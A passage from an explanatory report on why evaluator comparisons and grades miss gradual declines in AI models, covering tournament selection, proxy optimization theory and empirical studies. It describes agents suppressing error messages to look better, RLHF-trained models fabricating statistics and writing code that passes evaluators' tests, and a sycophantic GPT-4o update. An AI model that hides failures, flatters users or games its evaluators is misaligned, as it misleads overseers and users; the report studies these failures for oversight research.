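2. If y beats some item z, then z can be at most δ better than y. Otherwise the evaluator would have picked z.
3. So x is better than z by more than δ, and x beats z too.
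4. x also beats y itself, so x has at least one more win than y and ranks above it.

For example, if δ is 5 points and y is worth 69, y can beat only items worth 74 or less. An item worth 80 beats y and every item that y can beat.

No fixed procedure can guarantee an error smaller than 2δ. Suppose the evaluator picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The true values could be 0 for A, δ for B and 2δ for C, because the evaluator would then be wrong only about pairs whose values differ by no more than the threshold δ. A would be 2δ worse than C, the best item. Each item wins one comparison and loses one, so whichever item the procedure chose could be the one worth 0.

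A full round robin takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues found a cheaper way to choose one good item, with the same guarantee of 2δ:

1. Take about √n of the candidates and hold a round robin among them.
2. Compare the winner with all the other candidates, and eliminate those that lose to it.
3. Repeat until about √n candidates remain, then hold a final round robin and choose its winner.

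If the best item reaches the final, the round-robin proof applies. If an earlier winner eliminated it, that winner was at most δ worse. Every item more than 2δ below the best was therefore more than δ below that winner, and lost to it in the same round. The method needs at most about 2n^(3/2) comparisons. The table gives figures for 1,024 versions of a model.

| Method | Comparisons | Largest possible loss |
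|---|---|---|
| Compare each version only with the next | 1,023 | 1,023δ |
| Knockout tournament | 1,023 | 10δ |
| Ajtai and colleagues' method | at most 65,536 | 2δ |
| Full round robin | 523,776 | 2δ |

The knockout shows how much the choice of pairs matters. It uses no more comparisons than checking neighbours, but it picks its winner in only 10 rounds, each of which can lose at most δ. All the methods except the first require the developer to keep old versions of the model.

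### Fifty updates and a saved original

Suppose an evaluator can't detect differences smaller than δ, and each update makes a model 0.9δ worse. The developer accepts every update because the evaluator can't tell the new version from the previous one. After 50 updates, the model is 45δ worse than the original.

Comparing the model with a saved copy of the original would have revealed the loss after two updates, when it grew from an undetectable 0.9δ to 1.8δ. If each update made the model only 0.1δ worse, the comparison would reveal the loss at the eleventh update, when it reached 1.1δ. But if the developer checked only every ten updates, losses of 0.9δ per update would make the model 9δ worse by the first check.

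The example assumes that every update pushes in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to make the model 0.9δ better or worse, the changes would mostly cancel out, and after 50 updates the model would typically be about 6δ from where it started. For the model to decline steadily, something must keep pushing it that way, such as a training signal that consistently rewards something harmful.

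The saved copy must also stay the same. If the developer replaces it with each newly approved version, the check again compares only consecutive versions. But the original becomes less useful for comparison as the model improves. Suppose the model first gains 20δ and then loses 0.9δ with each update. It will not look worse than the original until the 24th update of the decline, when it has lost 21.6δ.

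Saving every version solves this problem if the evaluator compares each new version with all the earlier ones. After two bad updates, the best earlier version then beats the new one. Over 50 updates, this takes 1,275 comparisons between versions instead of 50, and each may involve hundreds of prompts. Comparing each new version with only a few well-spaced earlier ones would take fewer comparisons but detect the decline later.

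### Large changes that people miss

People can also overlook large changes that happen gradually. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, asked people to find the one change in each of a series of photographs. An object appeared or disappeared, or part of the scene changed colour. Some participants saw the change happen gradually over 12 seconds. Others saw the original photograph, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the altered photograph. A separate group saw one photograph replace the other instantly. The table shows how often each group found the change.

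| Type of change | Instant | After a blank screen | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 57% | 64% |
| Colour | 92% | 41% | 31% |

Participants missed more than two-thirds of the gradual colour changes, even though they were watching for them. The true detection rate was probably lower, because people who saw only one photograph and guessed what would change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. The blank screen helped people find colour changes, but the result only just reached statistical significance, with 12 people in each group. For objects, the difference between the two conditions could easily be due to chance.

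The gradual changes were large enough for anyone to see if they looked at the right part of the picture, but nothing drew their attention there. One participant in a pilot study realised this and began to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the film ended, and then compare the final picture with her memory of the first.

A developer with saved outputs can do the same without relying on memory. An evaluator who has read a model's summaries every week for a year may not realise that the summaries have gradually stopped mentioning disagreements between trials. Putting one of this week's summaries beside one from the original model makes the difference easier to see. Photographs that change over 12 seconds are only a rough guide to how people read text that changes over months, but relying on evaluators to notice a gradual decline unprompted seems unwise.

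### When a visible gain outweighs the loss

Comparing a model with its original version shows only whether it is better or worse overall. In Elson's version of the self-torturer, every setting from 1 to 15 is better than 0, and 10 is the best. Someone who compared each new setting only with 0 would keep going well past 10. Comparing each new setting with all the earlier ones would help here, because setting 13 is worse than setting 10 by about 9 units.

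Saving every version does not help if the evaluator misjudges how much each quality matters. Suppose each update to a model that summarises medical research gains 1 point for readability and loses 0.9 points for accuracy. After 50 updates, the summaries have gained 50 points for readability and lost 45 for accuracy. An evaluator who weights the two equally will prefer them to the original summaries by 5 points. If accuracy matters twice as much as readability, the new summaries are 40 points worse. The evaluator makes the same mistake in every comparison, and it is more convincing when the latest version is compared with the original, because the apparent improvement is 50 times as large as between neighbouring versions.

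The developer could instead ask a narrower question, such as which summary reports the trials more accurately. The gain in readability would then no longer hide the loss of 45 points. But this works only if the developer thinks to ask about accuracy and the evaluator can judge it. There are some qualities that evaluators cannot judge, however large the loss.

### When the evaluator's standard shifts

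Evaluators can change during training too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency.

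The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. Participants acting as an ethics board read 240 research proposals and decided which to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If evaluators of AI outputs behave like this, they will become stricter as a model improves and may fail to notice its progress. A declining model would be more dangerous. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. By analogy, evaluators who see more and more faulty summaries may stop treating milder faults as faults and accept summaries they would have rejected at the start. But the researchers tested the effect of increasing frequency only with dots.

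Standards can also shift in the opposite direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search has found that when targets become rare, people grow more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target and miss more of them. Evaluators checking a good model for rare faults might therefore become less strict.

Participants in these experiments judged one item at a time, so the results apply more directly to acceptability thresholds than to comparisons. An evaluator who has become more lenient about faults in general will be equally lenient towards a new summary and an old one, and can still compare them correctly. The comparison may be wrong, however, if the evaluator's priorities have changed. After a year of reading polished summaries, an evaluator may care more about polish and less about accuracy. The original model's summaries would then look clumsy, and comparing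 new summaries with them would seem to confirm that the model had improved.

If the developer saves the evaluators' early verdicts, as well as early versions of the model, it can later check whether the evaluators' priorities have changed. Evaluators can judge some of the original pairs again without seeing their first choices. If they consistently choose differently, their priorities have probably changed, but the developer still has to decide which set of priorities was better. Reflection AI's annotators, for instance, may have had good reason to care less about thorough coverage once the model's answers were thorough.

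## Qualities the evaluator cannot see

An unseen attribute is a quality that matters but does not affect the evaluator's judgement. For example, an evaluator who has not read the migraine trials cannot tell whether a summary reports them accurately. Evaluators can notice losses in some other qualities once they are large enough, but they can miss a loss of any size in an unseen attribute, even if they compare each new version of a model with all the earlier ones.

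### Random change, sacrifice and concealment

An unseen attribute may change at random during training, because nothing in the comparisons pushes it either way. If gains and losses are equally likely, they mostly cancel out. In practice, losses may be more likely, since there are many more ways to misreport a trial than to report it correctly.

Training may also reduce a quality that evaluators cannot see because it competes with one they can. If summaries have a fixed length, a clearer storyline leaves less room for caveats and exact figures. Evaluators who notice only the storyline reward summaries that make this trade, so the losses accumulate over training.

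Outputs may also win comparisons by hiding a fault that the evaluator would have objected to. A summary that leaves out an awkward trial result looks more coherent than one that mentions it and struggles to explain it. Training can then change what the evaluator sees as well as the quality of the work, so evaluators may no longer see faults they could once recognise.

### Two visible attributes out of four

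*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models mathematically how an optimizer sacrifices attributes that its objective omits. A list of attributes describes the state of the world, and true utility rises with each of them. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so raising one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimizer receives a proxy for true utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it raises this proxy as far as the constraint allows.

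In their example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78). The table follows a path that uses the whole budget of 100 and keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being.

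| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Visible total | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 3.50 | 6.14 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The exchange is worthwhile at first because raising the visible attributes uses little of the budget. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, while going from 6.78 to 7.78 would use almost 15. Once all four attributes reach 5, raising any of them uses the same amount. After that, each gain in revenue or engagement is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and well-being, but the visible total keeps rising.

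Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase revenue, and so raise the proxy further. The proof requires all attributes to compete for the same resources, because lowering diversity helps only if it frees resources for revenue.

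An evaluator who sees only revenue and engagement and always picks the state with the higher visible total would prefer the last row of the table to every other row, although that row has the lowest true utility. If the evaluator chose by the Bradley–Terry formula instead, they would still prefer the last row to the best one about 98% of the time.

Grades based on the same two attributes would put the states in the same order, so the optimizer would end up in the same state. Grades would also show the size of each visible gain and the level reached, but this would only make the result look better. An acceptability threshold of 12 on the visible total would reject the best state, which scores 10, and accept the worst, which scores 14.1. The evaluator's limited view causes this failure, whether they compare states or grade them.

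### When the loss has no limit

True utility never falls below 14.1 in that example, but in other cases it can fall without limit. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple case with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone.

| Floor for beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
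|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the optimizer raise happiness by 0.07 while reducing beauty by 10. The proxy doesn't include beauty, so the optimizer will accept any loss of beauty to increase happiness, even slightly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the exact condition for losses like this. For every level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Changing the world far enough in any direction must therefore become either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, then for any proxy that ignores an attribute, and any level of utility however low, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimization ends at or below that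 level. Otherwise, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, and eventually almost none. This is enough if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never fall to almost nothing. Without diminishing returns, sacrificing an attribute can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each added unit of y replaces one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so utility keeps rising however far x falls.

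Neth argues that compactness is the wrong test of whether a proxy does harm. It is too weak because floors on the qualities may prevent the harm. With a floor of 0 for beauty, optimizing happiness from (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, although optimizing from (3, 3) lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can lead to a bad result even when there is such a limit.

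Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some ignored attribute start above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. The condition uses only the order of the states, so it makes sense even to someone who doubts that value has a numerical scale. The content example meets the condition because the best possible state with diversity at 0 has a utility of 17.3, slightly below the starting 17.6. Any proxy that ignores diversity therefore eventually does harm, but neither Neth's argument nor the original theorems show how soon the harm occurs.

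### Limiting change or changing the proxy

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider stopping the optimizer from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the content example, though, diversity and well-being take up about 92 of the 100 units in the budget, and revenue and engagement already use the other 8. The rule would therefore prevent the rise to 20 as well as the fall to 14.1. It allows progress only when some resources are unused or when those spent on the visible attributes could be divided better among them.

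A developer also cannot hold an attribute steady if nobody has thought of it. The practical alternative is to limit change of every kind, as preference tuning does when it penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports limiting optimisation, using a different mathematical model. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone are unlikely to supply that many. However, for any number of bits, there is some proxy containing that many that improves on the status quo, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The right limit is hard to choose. In the content example, the ideal place to stop is a visible total of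 10, but nothing about the visible attributes marks that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let a person inspect the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system can raise the proxy by any means, because it might destroy an ignored attribute for a tiny visible gain. They therefore assume that the system lowers ignored attributes only as far as the visible gain requires.

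The person then builds the proxy from the attributes where extra resources would add the most utility. At the start of the content example, spending slightly more on revenue or engagement adds utility at a rate of 0.25 per unit of budget, compared with 0.07 for diversity or well-being, so small gains in revenue and engagement raise utility overall. When all four attributes reach 5, the rate is 0.1 for each, so the person stops, with true utility at its maximum of 20. In less symmetrical cases, this procedure can stop too early. Combining the two remedies avoids this if utility has no increasing returns and the constraint is convex. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes where resources add the most and the least utility, and the system holds the others steady.

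This is difficult for the evaluator, who must notice that diversity and well-being are becoming scarce even though they were left out because they were hard to measure. The evaluator must also inspect the system often enough that it cannot go far wrong in between. Neth objects that the method requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

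Neth also discusses a less demanding strategy called chill optimization. The evaluator picks the best available proxy, watches only whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops to look for a new proxy when they get worse. This requires only relative judgement, and in the content example it would stop optimization soon after utility reached 20. But the judgement must cover everything that matters. An evaluator who compared only revenue and engagement would see steady improvement until the worst state in the table. Neth adds that harm may appear late or have another cause, and that the strategy needs a system people can switch off.

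### Weighing every attribute wrongly

Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only subset proxies, which leave some attributes out entirely. If the evaluator notices every attribute, a proxy might combine them all in a simpler formula, such as a plain sum when some attributes matter more than others. A proxy might also measure something that merely tends to accompany what people value. Neth still considers subset proxies worth studying, because they reflect the limits of measurement.

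Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by studying tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that people value but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. The content example shows how much a wrong rate can matter. Each row of the table gives the true utility of the state with the highest weighted total.

| Weights on revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being | True utility at the end |
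|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20.0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 19.0 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 10.3 |

Moderate errors in the weights do moderate harm here. But the proxy in the last row, which includes all four attributes, does worse than the one that ignores two of them.

Cross and colleagues proved how bad the result can get when the set of possible states is bounded. The limit depends on the frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some tradeoff proxy is certain to drive true utility to a given level or lower if and only if some frontier state has a utility that low. In the content example, the worst frontier states put the whole budget into one attribute and have a utility of 10. The state with all four attributes at 0 is worse, but no tradeoff proxy leads there, because every attribute could still rise. They also describe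 a restaurant agent whose goals include both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. One extreme of its frontier is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody, so some proxy that gives weight to both goals would lead the agent to that extreme.

They also asked whether a proxy would be safe if it matched human values almost everywhere. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1 is correct for 75% of the settings, yet maximizing it causes the crash. With a million settings, a proxy with one such error would be correct for 99.9999% of them and still lead to the crash. If people consider some settings perfect, the proxy must misjudge all of those too for this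 to happen. In a continuous world, the misjudged region can be arbitrarily small.

An evaluator who tests a proxy on random cases would almost never find an error this rare. However, these results show only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that training would not naturally produce a tiny spike of misplaced value. The harm also depends on optimization strong enough to find the misjudged state. The researchers recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer that picked at random from the top 1% of a million settings would cause the crash only once in 10,000 choices.

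### When hiding a failure wins

In all these models, the policy cannot affect which qualities the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where it can. The evaluator sees a record of what a policy did and judges how likely each possible explanation of that record is. It then values the record at the average value of those possibilities, weighted by their likelihood. Its choices between records follow the Bradley–Terry model. With enough comparisons, standard training finds the policy whose records look best to the evaluator.

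Their main example is a software agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on the driver. The evaluator reads a log. Installing only the driver is worth 1 point and installing both is worth 11. If the second installation fails, the result is worth −4 when the log reports the error and −5 when the agent has suppressed the message. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

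The table gives average values for two situations. In one, the second installation succeeds 50% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an ambiguous log hides a failure. In the other, these figures are 10% and 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
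|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, suppressing errors looks best to the evaluator, although reporting them is better. A reported failure loses the agent 4 points, while the evaluator values an ambiguous log at −2. The evaluator overestimates the trained policy more than it would the best policy, and the trained policy looks better as a result. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition concerns the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, so it applies whether or not the agent has any intentions.

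More suspicion would help here. Reporting errors would look best if the evaluator thought an ambiguous log had more than a five-in-six chance of hiding a failure. But in the second situation suspicion does harm. The agent should stop after installing the driver, yet the evaluator would then probably suspect a hidden failure. Training instead favours an attempt that will probably fail, because its log shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up true value and the evaluator underestimates it less.

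They prove that if no policy is both best-looking and truly best, training produces at least one of these faults. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy looks better and is worse. The best-looking policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

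The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. It applies both to DPO and to training with a reward model. Grading would not help, because an evaluator in the first situation would give the ambiguous log −2 and the honest report of failure −4. The evaluator's ignorance of how the policy behaves matters more. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. They would realise, for instance, that an ambiguous log from an agent that always tries CUDA and suppresses errors must hide a failure.

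### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

A developer who knew what the evaluator saw and believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues asked how much the comparisons would then reveal about what the evaluator really values. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model can write an accurate summary of the migraine trials, a vague but safe one, or a fabricated one. The accurate and fabricated summaries look the same, and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely. The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix:

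| What the evaluator sees | Accurate | Vague | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed summary | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A vague summary | 0 | 1 | 0 |

How good each kind of summary looks is the sum of the true values, each multiplied by the matching belief in that summary's row. If the true values are 10, 6 and 0, a detailed summary looks worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and a vague one looks worth 6, so the evaluator picks the vague summary about 73% of the time. Other sets of values would lead to exactly the same choices.

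| Accurate | Vague | Fabricated | Detailed looks worth | Vague looks worth | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | accurate |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 6 | fabricated |
| −20 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 6 | fabricated |

The evaluator's choices would all stay the same if any number were added to the value of the accurate summary and subtracted from the value of the fabricated one. A developer therefore could not tell whether the evaluator valued accuracy or fabrication, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. Grades of 5 and 6 would show the level of each apparent value, which comparisons do not, but they would not show the separate values of the accurate and fabricated summaries either.

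In general, two sets of values are indistinguishable if, apart from a constant, they differ only by amounts that the belief matrix turns into zeros. When a policy takes several steps, the value of a whole sequence must also be the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, so comparisons of one sequence can reveal the value of a state that also appears in another. This restriction sometimes removes the ambiguity completely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that how much ambiguity remains does not depend on the true values, so a developer with a good model of the evaluator's beliefs could check for ambiguity before collecting any comparisons.

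Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can also backfire. If the corrected method happened to settle on the wrong set of values, it would choose the fabricated summary, which is worth 0, while standard training would choose the vague one, which is worth 6. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, Lang and colleagues found that standard training never reached the best policy and that the corrected method reached it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the true values ambiguous. In the fourth test, the agent trained with the corrected method kept suppressing error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed them, so the comparisons could not rule out that the evaluator placed extra value on suppressing them.

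Random confusion is much easier to correct. In another of their examples, two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator correctly identifies which one occurred two-thirds of the time. The actions then appear to be worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0 and (1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(2) = 1. Only one pair of true values, up to a constant, would produce these apparent values, so a developer who knows the error rate can recover the true gap of 3. The developer cannot do this when two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator.

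Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements based on partial information, which are easier to collect, with a few based on full information. Suppose an evaluator had read the migraine trials and repeatedly compared a summary they knew to be accurate with the vague one. That would add the row (1, 0, 0) to the matrix, and only one set of values, up to a constant, would then fit all the comparisons.

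## Drift measured in models trained on comparisons

A policy can win approval by hiding its faults from the evaluator. Researchers have measured this by training a policy on an evaluator's judgements, then checking its outputs against known answers or a more capable judge. In several experiments, the evaluator's approval rose while quality stalled or fell. Using grades from the same evaluator instead of comparisons would seldom have prevented this, and sometimes grades helped cause it.

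### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7B models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people check the models' work before and after training. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run and test it.

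The researchers tried three sources of reward. For the questions, one reward model learned from pairwise votes on Chatbot Arena and another from people's evaluations of answers and arguments. They rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
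|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, pairwise votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed.

The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quotations, and it stopped contradicting itself when arguing for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against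 540), so they were not being lazy.

These evaluators gave absolute judgements on one output at a time and were still misled. Wrong outputs became more convincing under all three rewards, though only one of the rewards came from comparisons. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### The GPT-4o update

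On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the model. These results and most of the automated evaluations were favourable. Some expert testers, who had spent much longer with the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based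 on the user results, which it later called the wrong decision. It published neither the win rates nor any measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

Absolute judgements contributed to this failure, because the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Users who rate one reply, or choose between two, may also struggle to notice a fault that does much of its harm over many conversations.

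OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a later account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and let testers' concerns block a release even when user tests looked good. It reported no measured effect of these changes in either account.

### Length and tone in public arenas

Votes in public arenas also reward presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimates how much for Chatbot Arena, which the group ran. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

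P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + γz)))

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature of style, such as length, divided by their total, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. Fitting r and γ together separates a model's strength from the advantage its style gives it.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while bullet lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. One unit of extra length therefore raises an answer's chance of beating an equally strong rival from 50% to about 56%, and one unit of extra lists raises it to about 51%. A unit is probably one standard deviation. If the correction leaves out length, the weight on lists rises to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists.

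Although these weights were modest, the correction dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena's 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found a similar weight for length (0.238) and almost none for emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the weights for tone were much smaller than the weight for length, so much of that advantage probably came from other differences between the answers.

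None of this proves that the models got worse, because the arenas had no independent measure of quality. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may often be better. *Style Over Substance* (2025) gives more direct evidence of harm. It reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Nobody collected grades from the arenas' voters, so it is unclear whether grading would have reduced the effect of style. It might have, since irrelevant features swayed AI judges less when they graded answers than when they compared them in experiments by Tripathi and colleagues.

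Correcting for style makes rankings agree better with one another. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an AI judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena voters favour long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected ranking is more accurate. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another arena that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

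Another remedy is to have evaluators judge qualities such as accuracy separately. In *Style Over Substance*, this significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference for crowd workers.

### When more optimization makes things worse

Tracking a policy's decline throughout training takes more judgements than people can easily supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the results. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization.

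They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the d inside the brackets, so the decline is more gradual.

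Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the quality the policy could reach at a given distance from that point.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error in a reward model does no harm if it is the same for every answer. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors only make the real gain in quality smaller than the gain in score. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, for example, half of any gain in score is real. Quality generally falls only when the errors favour particular kinds of output, which the policy then learns to produce.

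Over-optimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, with DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model

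average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 10 million allow 4.9. Allowing more divergence than the comparisons can support brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

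Researchers tested the pattern by training reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70B reward model. Gains grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Grades would not raise this theoretical limit. The part of the proof about the number of comparisons depends only on which answers the evaluator has seen, so the same limit would apply if the evaluator reported each answer's exact quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows over-optimization with grades in practice. An AI judge graded a policy's answers to medical questions against a rubric. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment on science questions, the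 true score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Judges that compare and judges that grade

Some experiments have used both formats in the same training setup. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose judgements they treated as correct. They then used the small models as judges to train policies.

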